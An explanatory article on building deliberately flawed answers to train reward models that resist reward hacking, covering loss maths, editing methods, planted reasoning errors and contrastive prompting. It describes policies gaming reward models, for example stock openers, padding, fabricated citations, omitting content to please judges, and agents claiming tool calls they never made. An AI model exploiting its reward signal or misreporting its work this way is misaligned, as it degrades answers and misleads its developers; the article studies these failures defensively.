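# Synthetic Flawed Responses as Hard Negatives in Reward Model Training

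## What are synthetic flawed answers, and what problem are they meant to solve?

A synthetic flawed answer is a deliberately bad reply to a prompt. A developer takes a good answer and plants an error in it, cuts off its ending or pads it with empty sentences, or asks a language model to write a slightly worse answer from scratch. The developer then pairs the bad answer with a good one to the same prompt and uses the pair to train a reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers during its training. The flawed answers are meant to make it harder for the language model to raise its score without giving better answers.

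Reward models come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that became widely known through ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they collect human judgements about which of two answers is better and train the reward model on them. Finally, they adjust the language model, called the policy at this stage, so that its answers score higher with the reward model. Developers now combine RLHF with reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics and coding. Many tasks, such as clinical counselling and creative writing, can't be checked this way, and Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* that reward models built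 on preferences remain valuable for them.

### How a reward model learns from pairs

Each training example holds a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$. The reward model is usually a language model with one extra layer, which turns its internal representation of the finished answer into a single number, $r(x, y)$. The data contain no correct values for that number, only comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links the two by treating the difference between the scores as a measure of how likely the chosen answer is to win:

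$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The difference inside the brackets is the margin. A margin of 0 means a probability of 0.5, a margin of 2 about 0.88, and a margin of 4 about 0.98. Training lowers the average of the following loss over all pairs, which is the same as raising the probability that the model assigns to the recorded choices:

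$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt would leave this loss unchanged. A score of 3.2 is therefore meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt, and the model learns what makes an answer bad only from the contrasts in its training pairs.

### How a policy learns from the score

In a common recipe the policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, 16 in the experiments by Baldo and colleagues, and the reward model scores each one. The algorithm then makes the answers above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Most developers also charge the policy for drifting away from the model it started as. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, write the full objective as

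$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{0}\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_0$ the starting model, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ a measure of how far apart their answers are (the Kullback-Leibler, or KL, divergence) and $\beta$ the price of moving away. A milder form of optimisation needs no training of the policy at all: in best-of-n selection, the developer samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

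Because the algorithm compares answers with one another, a small but reliable bonus for a surface feature is enough to harm training. Answers with that feature keep scoring above average, so the policy produces more and more of them.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking happens when a policy's reward score rises but its answers get no better, or get worse. Usually, the reward score rises throughout training, while an outside measure of quality rises at first and then falls. Researchers call this pattern overoptimisation.

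Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements. Asking people to judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the humans. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons. The researchers trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, optimised policies against the smaller models, and watched what happened to the gold score. It rose and then fell, both under reinforcement learning and under best-of-n selection. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score under best-of-n followed

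$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and its data (this $\beta$ is not the $\beta$ in the objective above). The curve peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$, and the gain falls back to zero at twice that distance. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores but did not remove the decline.

Baldo and colleagues recently trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on each of two tasks, counselling and creative writing. In counselling, the reward model had been trained on the preferences of clinical psychologists. The reward score kept rising, but the policy's result on MindEval, a benchmark of mental health conversations, peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. In creative writing, the policy's result on an outside benchmark fell from a peak of 58.9 to 54.8. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies opened with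 "Okay", and almost all of the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. In extreme cases, a policy can produce only an opener and no answer. A single "Okay" is harmless, and a reward model that scores one reply at a time cannot detect that the other replies begin the same way.

As optimisation proceeds, true quality typically rises and then falls, but not always. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model whose score equals true quality plus a constant. The score is wrong for every answer, but it ranks answers perfectly, so selecting the highest-scoring answer cannot do harm. The errors that matter are those in the direction that optimisation pushes the policy.

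### What ordinary preference data leave out

In most preference data, the rejected answer is a natural negative, meaning that a model produced it without being told to include flaws. It may differ from the chosen answer in accuracy, length, tone and layout all at once, and the label records which answer was preferred but not why.

As a toy example, suppose that a reward model's score is $a$ times an answer's correctness plus $b$ times its length, and that in every training pair the chosen answer is correct and has one more unit of both correctness and length than the rejected one. The chosen answer then scores $a + b$ higher. A model with $a = 4$ and $b = 0$ fits these data as well as a model with $a = 0$ and $b = 4$, although the second rewards only length. Length has become a shortcut, a surface feature that predicts the label but does not make an answer good. *Reward Bias Substitution*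 (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem that many different reward functions explain the same preferences, and a larger sample does not settle which of them is right.

Real data are less extreme. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 answer pairs from a dataset that developers have used to train many open reward models. When only one answer in a pair used list-style formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used technical jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The researchers then gave reward models pairs of rewritten answers that differed mainly in one feature (length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness). On average, having more of the feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and at −0.12 with human judges' choices. The gap varied by feature. People also liked structured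 answers, so the reward models disagreed with the human majority only about 15% of the time on structure, compared with more than half the time on jargon and vagueness.

A reward model can thus strongly favor longer answers even when its training data favors them only mildly. In some datasets the length difference is smaller still. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports an average of about 956 characters for chosen answers and 940 for rejected ones, a gap that leaves a model very little to exploit.

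Some defects hardly ever occur in the training data. Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy to search for answers that one reward model scored highly and another scored badly. They found that leading reward models, including one with 340 billion parameters, gave high scores to answers with no punctuation and to answers with random text in the middle. Models trained to answer well rarely write such answers, so nobody had needed to reject them before. If a defect never appears in a training pair, the loss doesn't directly affect how the reward model scores it. *Position* (2026) reports a similar problem with reward models for robots. These models could usually rank clearly different outcomes on simple pick-and-place tasks, with an accuracy of 0.72 to 0.77, but they predicted high rewards for good and bad outcomes alike. The paper attributes this to a lack of explicit examples of bad behaviour.

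### Why the flaw should be hard to spot

Synthetic flawed answers address both gaps. Editing a good answer leaves most of its features unchanged, and a developer can plant a rare defect in as many training examples as needed. In the toy example, if the wrong answer is the same length as the right one, the margin is $a$ alone, and the model that scores answers only by length can no longer distinguish them.

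In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) built bad answers that contain critical errors but look better than the good ones. They assumed that a model's biases come from its earlier training data and that enough counter-examples would offset them. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) instead tried to change one real quality of an answer at a time, such as factual accuracy. They also added tie pairs, which are two answers labeled "equally good", to teach the reward model to ignore everything other than these qualities.

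Both groups want hard negatives, which are rejected answers that the current reward model scores close to or above the chosen answer. Hardness depends on this score, not on whether the answer is synthetic or natural. Synthetic gibberish is usually easy to reject, while a fluent natural answer with one arithmetic mistake may be very hard. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for reward models, draws its confusable negatives from both real mistakes and deliberate edits, and aims for ones that can't be identified by verbosity or formatting. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that answers borrowed from unrelated problems are often too easy, and that artificial edits can leave superficial traces, which the model may learn to use as a shortcut.

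The preference for hard negatives follows from the loss. Write $m$ for the margin. The loss for one pair is $-\log \sigma(m)$, and its derivative with respect to $m$ is $-(1 - \sigma(m))$, which equals $-\sigma(-m)$. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the reward model's parameters $\theta$ is

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\,\sigma(-m)\; \nabla_\theta \big[r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big]$$

The factor $\sigma(-m)$ sets how strongly the pair pulls on the model:

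| Margin | Probability that the chosen answer wins | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.982 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 |

A pair with margin 0 has about 28 times the weight of a pair with margin 4. Once a reward model confidently rejects gibberish, more gibberish teaches it almost nothing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls this an implicit form of hard-example mining, and *APLOT* (2025) reaches the same result for a version of the loss with a required minimum margin. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) concludes that better rejected answers make more informative pairs. This weighting also amplifies labeling mistakes. If an edit fails to make an answer worse and the reward model rightly scores it above the original, the pair trains the model in the wrong direction with nearly full weight.

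The weight is only half of the gradient, however. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, point to the other factor, the gradient of the score difference, which shrinks when the model represents the two answers in nearly the same way. For the final scoring layer they show that the size of the update is exactly

$$\sigma(-m)\,\lVert h_c - h_r \rVert$$

where $h_c$ and $h_r$ are the model's internal representations of the chosen and the rejected answer. A minimal edit, say one wrong digit in a long solution, tends to produce a margin near 0 and so a healthy weight of about 0.5, but it also tends to produce a tiny distance. The update can be weak even when the model ranks the pair the wrong way round. On RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, the reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the smallest gradients. Xie and colleagues rescaled each pair by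 its distance and gained more than 5% in that category. A small margin, then, makes a pair worth learning from without ensuring that the model learns much from it.

### Three claims

The hope behind synthetic flawed answers is that they teach a reward model to penalise the defects that a policy would later exploit. That hope contains three claims, each of which could fail while the one before it holds:

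- The reward model learns to reject the planted defect, including in answers it has not seen.
- It also rejects the same defect when the defect arises naturally, in answers that a model wrote while trying to do well.
- A policy that a developer optimises against this reward model stops exploiting the defect, and does not simply move on to another one.

New pairs made the same way can test the planted-defect claim, but they are weak evidence about natural errors, since the reward model may have learned to recognise traces of editing. The claim about the policy is the most demanding. Baldo and colleagues tested a version of it in their counselling task. They took answers in which their policy had exploited the reward model, paired each with a clean answer to the same prompt, and added about 15,000 such pairs to an original set of about 30,000. These defects were real, so the test did not depend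 on transfer from planted errors. The retrained reward model was about as accurate as the old one on the test set (78.61% against 78.48%), but a new policy still hacked it, mostly in different ways. This is one reward model in one domain, but the result is consistent with the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), which reports that repeated retraining on fresh feedback slows overoptimisation, with smaller gains each time.

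Lamparth and colleagues found the same kind of displacement after a much simpler correction. When they subtracted a length penalty from the reward score, the policy's answers became shorter, as intended, but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Confidence and accuracy had not changed without the penalty, so the penalty caused the shift. They also proved that no score on a fixed set of test answers can show whether a bias has been removed or has moved elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. To find out, a developer has to optimise a policy against the corrected reward model and track several biases in the policy's answers.

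## How is a good answer damaged on purpose?

The most controlled way to make a synthetic flawed answer is to change one thing in a good answer. Even then, most edits also change something the developer did not intend, such as length or tone.

### One answer, damaged six ways

Take the question "At what temperature does water boil in Denver, and why?" and this good answer of 31 words:

> Water boils at about 95 °C in Denver. The city lies about 1,600 metres above sea level, where the air pressure is lower. The exact figure shifts slightly with the weather.

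The question has two parts, a temperature and a reason, and the last sentence is a caveat that the facts call for. Six edits produce six rejected answers:

| Damaged answer | Intended defect | Unintended change |
|---|---|---|
| Water boils at about **91 °C** in Denver. The city lies about 1,600 metres above sea level, where the air pressure is lower. The exact figure shifts slightly with the weather. | Wrong number | None in length or tone |
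| Water boils at about 95 °C in Denver. The exact figure shifts slightly with the weather. | Missing reason | Half as long (16 words) |
| Water boils at about 95 °C in Denver. The city lies about 1,600 metres above | Missing ending | Half as long (15 words), no final full stop |
| Water boils at about 95 °C in Denver. The city lies about 1,600 metres above sea level, where the air pressure is lower. The exact figure shifts slightly with the weather. **Denver is the capital of Colorado and has several professional sports teams.** | Irrelevant material | Longer (43 words), more true facts |
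| **I'm not entirely sure, but I think** water boils at about 95 °C in Denver. The city lies about 1,600 metres above sea level, where the air pressure is lower. The exact figure shifts slightly with the weather. | Needless hedge | Longer (38 words), chattier tone |
| Water boils at about 95 °C in Denver. The city lies about 1,600 metres above sea level, where the air pressure is lower. The exact figure shifts slightly with the weather. **Source: Marlow, T. (2011). Boiling Points at High Altitude, p. 84.** | Invented citation | Longer (42 words), more scholarly tone |

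Marlow's book does not exist. Only the wrong number changes neither length nor tone. The six damaged answers average 31 words, the same as the original, so length would not predict the label across the whole set. It would still do so within individual types of defect, because every answer with a missing part is shorter than its partner and every answer with an invented citation is longer.

### Wrong facts, missing parts and missing endings

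A developer plants a wrong fact because the policy may learn to write fluent, confident claims that the reward model cannot check. The developer changes one name, date or number and keeps the rest of the wording, the order and the length. The change has to be large enough to matter. Replacing 95 °C with 94 °C would hardly make the Denver answer worse, since the true figure varies with the weather. Mathematical solutions are easier to break. In *Subtle Errors in Reasoning* (2024), a model edits its own correct solutions by replacing or swapping numbers and symbols or by deleting a term, and nearly any such edit makes the solution wrong. The paper uses the pairs of correct and edited solutions to train the policy, not a reward model.

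Code allows equally small edits. In *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) had three OpenAI models damage real lines of code from public repositories. Each edit replaced a method name with an invented one, added a fake argument to a call, used an undefined variable, or imported a nonexistent package. The original line serves as the correct answer, so nobody has to run the program to know which version is right. The main result was a gain of 18.8 points in exact matches on a test of such errors, but the model was fine-tuned on the correct lines alone, so the gain is not evidence that the wrong lines helped.

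Omission targets a different exploit, in which a policy can skip the difficult part of a task and still score well if everything it writes is true. The developer deletes a required element from a good answer and keeps the remaining sentences word for word. This shortens the answer unless the developer fills the gap with harmless text.

Judge models tend to overlook omissions. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model reviewed 240 lists of acceptable answers to a vocabulary task. It caught 70.6% of the wrong entries when two had been added to a list, but restored only 10.0% of the correct entries when two were missing. The 70.6% overstates how well the model detects errors, because it also proposed removing an average of about two entries from lists that had nothing wrong with them. A 72-billion-parameter model narrowed the gap only by proposing many unsupported additions.

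Sometimes a judge misses omissions because its prompt tells it to ignore them. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) prints the prompt of a judge model that checks AI-written clinical notes in a working product. The prompt told the judge not to flag information that appeared in the visit transcript but not in the note. A policy trained against such a judge could raise its score by writing less.

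Cutting a good answer short imitates replies that begin well and then stop. This doesn't require a language model, since a program can cut at a random point or keep only the first sentence. The remaining text is unchanged, but the cut can leave a broken sentence or a missing full stop, and a reward model could learn to detect those flaws instead of missing content.

A subtler version reads like a complete answer but never states the final answer. For Denver, it might be: "The boiling point falls by about 1 °C for every 300 metres of altitude, and Denver lies about 1,600 metres up." Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, built a test set that includes 250 answers of this kind. The questions were about images, and a judge model scored the answers against a checklist. The judge gave undeserved credit 11.5% of the time when the final answer was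 missing, 5.6% of the time for plausible wrong answers, and 1.5% of the time for fluent answers to a different question. Yu and colleagues note that the working can mention the correct answer several times without giving it as the final answer.

### Padding, hedges and invented citations

To counter reward models that favor length, the developer keeps every correct sentence and inserts repetition or off-topic facts. Yu and colleagues' low figure for off-topic answers concerns replies that were entirely off-topic. A good answer with one stray sentence about sports teams is presumably harder to mark down, because it still contains all the required content.

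Before adding padded rejected answers, a developer should check whether the reward model already favors long or short answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) used a model to lengthen correct solutions to school mathematics problems from an average of 171 words to 477, then tested whether five reward models still preferred them to wrong solutions of about 184 words. An older reward model picked the correct solution more often when it was wordy. Several newer ones, trained on data that their developers had curated to remove a preference for length, picked it less often when it was wordy and sometimes preferred a concise wrong solution. Training on more padded rejected answers could strengthen this bias against long answers.

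Hedges are harder to label, because the right label depends on whether the answer is correct. The needless hedge in the Denver table follows a template from the same study, which puts "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of an answer. Fein and colleagues argue that a reward model able to do the task should score a correct answer $C$, an incorrect answer $I$ and their hedged versions $C+U$ and $I+U$ in this order:

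$$r(C) \ge r(C+U) \ge r(I+U) \ge r(I)$$

A hedge thus makes a correct answer worse and an incorrect answer better. All five reward models significantly preferred the direct wrong answer to the hedged one, which violates the last inequality. Their accuracy also fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer contained the hedge. Reward models like these already penalise hedging too much, and training them on pairs where the hedged answer is always the rejected one would make them penalise it more.

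Such a reward model encourages overconfident answers. To anticipate this, the developer removes a needed hedge. In the Denver answer, the developer would replace the first "about" with "exactly" and delete the last sentence. This shortens the answer to 23 words and also makes it false, so the pair no longer differs only in tone. RewardHackBench, a test set from *HARVE* (2026), also includes removed caveats among its defects.

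Confident wording seems to mislead larger judge models less. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) paired wrong answers in assertive language with correct answers in tentative language. Three judge models chose the correct answer between 92.4% and 99.0% of the time.

The same judges made many more errors when the wrong answers included fake studies and institutional names. Accuracy was 78.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, 71.2% for gpt-oss-120b and 51.0% for Gemma 4 26B. The procedure also degraded the correct answers, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the citations. But citations and other signs of authority probably explain some of the errors, because warning Gemma about them in the prompt raised its accuracy to 74.8%.

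*Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) has a model fill in a citation template with a random surname and initial, a year between 1990 and 2024, a title containing keywords from the claim, and a page number. The Denver citation follows this template. The claim it supports is still true, and the text gives no sign that the book is fictitious. A reward model that cannot look up the book may learn only that citations are bad. Giving the chosen answer a real reference in the same format would keep length and tone the same in both answers, but the reward model would still need to know which book exists.

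There is good evidence that policies invent sources, and weaker evidence that rewards cause it. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve open models at different stages of training. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in models that had been through post-training (the instruction and preference training that follows pretraining), but not in the original three base models. The effect was 47.8 percentage points larger in the post-trained models. Naboulsi then trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, with no information about whether the sources existed. It ranked the post-trained models' output higher 86% of the time, largely because that output contained more citations. Instruction following could also explain the rise in fabrication, and Naboulsi's verdict on reward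 hacking is "possibly, but not proven". Settling the question would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

### Fixed rules and rewriting models

A developer can make most of these edits with a fixed rule or ask a language model to make them. A rule might swap a number, delete the second sentence or add a set phrase. Anyone can run it again and get the same result, and the developer knows exactly what changed. But a rule's edits vary little. If every hedged answer begins with the same seven words, the reward model can learn those words without learning anything about hedging.

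A language model can tailor the defect to the answer. In *LegalDrill* (2026), a model receives a contract, a question, the correct answer and a description of an error. It then plays a confused student whose reasoning contains that error and leads to the opposite conclusion, and it must not mention the error. Srivastava and colleagues likewise use a model to degrade one named quality of an answer. Such rewrites vary more than rule-based edits and can damage text that no simple rule could handle, but the model may also change other things. *Cooper* (2025) asks for a wrong solution similar in length to the correct one. This roughly controls length but nothing else, because the prompt also asks for wrong reasoning throughout.

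Models also leave their own stylistic habits in the text. Erfanian and colleagues noticed that one of their three generators overused one style of method name and that another invented decorators (labels attached to functions) typical of particular programming frameworks. They used several generators partly to reduce the effect of these habits. Yu and colleagues instead added checks: the model that rewrote an answer also recorded which checklist items the new version met, two other judge models reviewed that record, and a program removed rewrites that accidentally contained the correct answer.

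Plan-RewardBench, the benchmark from *Aligning Agents via Planning*, uses both methods. It contains 1,171 pairs of trajectories. A trajectory is the full record of an AI agent's work on a task, including its messages, its calls to tools such as search or booking services, and the tools' replies. About 70% of the trajectories come from agents that were trying to do the task. Another 22% were made through small edits by language models, and 8% through rule-based edits.

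The rules follow the type of task:

- In planning tasks, they drop or swap a constraint such as a budget or a time limit, corrupt a dependency between steps, introduce an arithmetic mistake, or replace an item with a similar one.
- Where no available tool fits the request, they add a pointless tool call or a claim to have used a tool that the agent never called.
- After a tool returns an error, they make the agent repeat the failed call unchanged, misdiagnose the problem or give up too early.
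- Where the agent should refuse, they make it refuse late, comply, or blame a lack of ability instead of declining on principle.

In the language-model edits, a model turns high-scoring trajectories into near misses. It may change only the agent's visible text, not the tool calls or tool replies, and it must introduce one intended failure and keep the style similar. For example, it might make the agent keep following a constraint that the user has changed. The researchers discard any edited trajectory that contradicts the tool records in an unintended way, alters the user's request, or stands out by its length or formatting.

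This kept the chosen and rejected trajectories similar in length in six of the benchmark's seven task groups. In the group where no tool fits, for example, the chosen trajectories average 1,363 tokens (word fragments) and the rejected ones 1,358. In the refusal group, the averages are 1,219 and 2,233, so a judge could do well there by picking the shorter trajectory. That group has only 51 pairs, and their lengths are hard to equalise because complying with a request usually takes more words than declining it.

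Two people also compared the trajectories in 291 of the pairs. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) ranged from 0.71 to 0.86 depending on the task. This shows that people can tell which trajectory is better fairly consistently, though it doesn't measure how often they agreed with the benchmark's labels. The best automatic evaluator averaged 69.96% across the task groups. The paper proposes using such pairs to train reward models but does not train one.

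Inspecting length catches only one unintended change. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (2026) describes a more general check, in which a judge model scores both answers twice, once on the criterion that the edit was meant to damage and once on overall quality without seeing the criterion. If $\Delta_A$ is the gap between the two answers on the criterion and $\Delta_B$ the gap in overall quality, the attribution ratio is

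$$AR = \frac{\Delta_A}{\max(\Delta_A, \Delta_B) + \varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The method keeps a pair only if both gaps are positive and the ratio is at least 0.6. Suppose a hedge lowers the Denver answer's score for directness by 1 point but its overall score by 4. The ratio is 0.25, which suggests that the edit damaged something besides directness, and the pair goes. The check has a cost for hard negatives. If an invented citation impresses the judge so much that the damaged answer gets the higher overall score, $\Delta_B$ is negative and the method discards the pair, although this is exactly the mistake that the reward model needs to unlearn.

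### Planting an error in a chain of reasoning

The Denver answer also shows why reasoning is harder to damage. Suppose the developer changes the altitude from 1,600 metres to 600. At a drop of 1 °C for every 300 metres, water would then boil at about 98 °C. If the answer still says 95 °C, it contradicts its own earlier steps, which may reveal the edit. To make the flawed solution convincing, the developer has to work out the later steps from the false one, as a person who had made the mistake would.

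This matters most for process reward models, which score each step of a solution and not only the final answer. They need examples where the first bad step is known. Having people mark that step is very expensive. A cheaper method continues the solution several times from each step and counts how often it reaches the correct answer, but this measures the step's quality only indirectly.

Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, avoid both by building the reasoning in formal logic first and turning it into prose afterwards. Their method has five steps:

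1. **Build a correct chain.** The program starts from a conclusion and works backwards through rule templates to basic facts. A symbolic prover, a program that checks logical deductions, confirms that every step follows.
2. **Damage one step.** The program picks a step $k$ and an error that suits the rule used there. A rule saying that exactly one of two statements is true can suffer from treating them as equivalent, for instance, while an "if A then B" rule can be read backwards.
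3. **Recompute the rest.** The false conclusion becomes part of what is known, and the prover works out all later steps from it.
4. **Check the damage.** The prover tests whether the false conclusion follows from the steps before $k$. If it does, the step is not an error and the program rejects the example.
5. **Translate both chains into prose.** A language model writes up the correct and the damaged chain with the same background story, names and phrasing for each fact. It avoids words such as "mistake" or "unsupported" that would give the label away.

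Write $s_t^+$ and $s_t^-$ for step $t$ of the correct and the damaged chain, $\mathcal{P}_k$ for everything known before step $k$, and $\tilde{c}_k$ for the false conclusion. The pair must then satisfy

$$s_t^- = s_t^+ \ \text{ for } t < k, \qquad \mathcal{P}_k \nvdash \tilde{c}_k$$

where $\nvdash$ means "does not prove".

For example, suppose exactly one of Ana and Ben is at home, exactly one of Ben and Cleo is at home, and Ana is out. The correct chain concludes that Ben is at home and then that Cleo is out. If we misread the first rule to mean that Ana and Ben are always in the same place, we conclude that Ben is out, and recomputing the next step puts Cleo at home. The prover cannot derive "Ben is out" from the original facts, so the example passes. Only the first step contains a mistake, because the second follows logically from the false premise that Ben is out.

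About a fifth of the 20,000 training examples skip this derivability check. Their errors lie in the structure of the argument, such as circular reasoning, repeated steps or a missing prerequisite, and the conclusion may well be true. The program checks the order and direction of the reasoning instead. In one example, the damaged chain uses a rule before establishing a fact that the rule needs, but reaches the same conclusion as the correct chain, so checking final answers would not catch the error. The damaged chain also has six steps and the correct one has seven, so even this method can produce chains of different lengths.

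Chi and Wang trained process reward models from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, labelling the damaged step and everything after it as invalid. They tested the reward models with best-of-8 selection on seven logical reasoning benchmarks. The untrained base model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and the reward model scored every step. Each solution's score was its lowest step score. The table gives the average accuracy of the selected solutions.

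| How the solution was selected | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model as scorer | 0.528 | 0.567 |
| Best comparison model trained on other data | 0.575 | 0.610 |
| Reward model trained on planted errors | 0.591 | 0.615 |
| Most common answer, no reward model | 0.609 | 0.540 |

Scorers trained on planted errors beat the base scorer by 6.3 and 4.8 points, but beat the best comparison model by only 1.6 and 0.5. On an object-tracking task, the comparison models scored higher (0.488 against 0.396 for Llama, 0.667 against 0.562 for Qwen).

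The paper reports an average of 0.574 for majority voting with Llama, but its seven benchmark scores average 0.609, which would put voting ahead of the reward model. The temporal reasoning score is also doubtful, because the paper reports 0.720 for voting and 0.604 for an ideal selector, which succeeds whenever any of the eight solutions is correct and so cannot do worse than voting. The Llama results therefore do not establish that the reward model improves on voting.

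Transfer to mathematics was limited. Chi and Wang tested it with ProcessBench, in which a model must find the earliest error in a mathematical solution. The Llama model's average F1 score, which combines performance on solutions with and without errors, rose from 4.1 out of 100 before training to 10.0 with 5,000 planted-error examples and 19.2 with 20,000. The rise with more data suggests that some of what the model learned from artificial logic puzzles carried over, but 19.2 is still low. Part of the gain may come from learning to judge single steps at all, which the base model had little practice in. Chi and Wang do not report a comparison for mathematics with the same amount of ordinary step-by-step training data, which would help to separate the two effects.

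## How is a model prompted to write a worse answer?

A developer can also start from the prompt instead of a finished good answer. The developer tells a language model to write a bad answer, or to answer a different question well, and labels the result as rejected. The label comes from the instruction, so nobody has to compare the two answers, and the model can produce flaws that no editing rule would cover. But the label is right only if the model did what the developer intended.

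### A good prompt and a bad prompt

Labelling by prompt goes back to *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023), short for reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation. *RLCD* aimed to make a small model more harmless and helpful without human labels. In the usual alternative, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model writes two answers to the same prompt and a language model picks the better one. The answers are often about equally good, so the pick is close to a guess. In one example, a user wanted to spread a damaging claim about someone. Both answers helped the user do this, and the labelling model gave one a 58% chance of being better.

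Yang and colleagues made two copies of each prompt and added a short note in brackets just before the assistant's reply. One note asked for a harmless response and the other asked for a harmful one. The model answered both copies, and the answer to the copy asking for a harmless response automatically became the chosen one.

They followed two rules when writing the notes. The notes should push the answers in opposite directions, and the two prompts should otherwise look as alike as possible, so that the answers differ in little else. A pair such as "write a careful, detailed answer" and "write a bad answer" would break the second rule, because the answers would also differ in length. In their experience, the second rule often deserved more attention than the first.

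They then trained reward models on the pairs and tested them on 2,000 comparisons labelled by people. Chance is 50%.

| Task and model that wrote the answers | RLAIF accuracy | RLCD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, LLaMA-7B | 35.6% | 52.4% |
| Harmlessness, LLaMA-30B | 45.7% | 55.9% |
| Helpfulness, LLaMA-7B | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| Helpfulness, LLaMA-30B | 66.2% | 66.7% |

RLCD did better throughout, though 52.4% is hardly better than guessing. Yang and colleagues also trained policies against these reward models. When LLaMA-7B wrote the answers, human raters preferred the RLCD policies to the RLAIF policies on every task. The ratings were much closer with LLaMA-30B. The raters judged overall quality, not whether a policy exploited a particular flaw.

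Another experiment kept the RLCD answers but had the model relabel them afterwards. With LLaMA-7B, GPT-4 preferred the policies trained on the original prompt labels in 76% to 89% of comparisons. With LLaMA-30B, those policies had only a slight advantage on harmlessness prompts, and GPT-4 preferred them less than half the time on helpfulness (47.3%) and story outlines (36.4%). Prompt labels were most useful when the model could write a bad answer on request but could not recognise one. Current models judge answers far better than LLaMA-30B did, so checking each pair after writing it is probably worthwhile.

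*Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) argues that the prompt meant to produce the better answer may not do so, because the model can misunderstand the instruction and sampling is random. Its method therefore also scores both answers.

RLCD makes the two answers more different to get cleaner labels, which tends to make the pairs easy. Yang and colleagues suggested that someone with a reliable labelling model could instead make the answers more similar. Most later work on synthetic flawed answers has taken that approach.

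### Choosing the label first

In *RLCD*, the model writes the bad answer without seeing the good one, whereas in *RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) it sees the other answer. The model first answers the prompt normally. The developer then chooses a label, "better" or "worse", and the model rewrites its first answer to match. *RM-Distiller* (2026) reproduces a version of the rewriting prompt, which is nearly the same for both labels. The model reads a list of quality aspects, picks a few, and edits the answer to be better or worse on those aspects. Only the "worse" label produces a synthetic flawed answer. With the "better" label, the rejected answer is the model's first one, which is a natural negative.

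Shen and colleagues defend the method with a weighting argument. Training on synthetic pairs amounts to training on human-labelled pairs in which each pair has a weight $w$. This weight is the ratio of how likely the two sources are to produce that labelled pair. For RMBoost,

$$w = \frac{q(l)\; q(y_2 \mid x, y_1, l)}{p(y_2 \mid x)\; p(l \mid x, y_1, y_2)}$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the first and second answers, $l$ is the label, $q$ describes the RMBoost procedure and $p$ describes ordinary answers with human labels. If $w$ is close to 1 everywhere, the synthetic pairs train the reward model towards the same goal as human-labelled ones. When RLAIF mislabels a pair, people would almost never give that label, so the denominator is close to zero and the weight becomes enormous.

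For RMBoost, Shen and colleagues cancel the two label terms, $q(l)$ and $p(l \mid x, y_1, y_2)$, arguing that both become uniform when the answers are swapped together with the label. This doesn't hold for an individual pair, because the swap doesn't change the chance that people agree with the label. If a model accidentally improves an answer it should have made worse, the weight is as large as under RLAIF. The advantage of RMBoost therefore depends on how rarely the rewriting fails.

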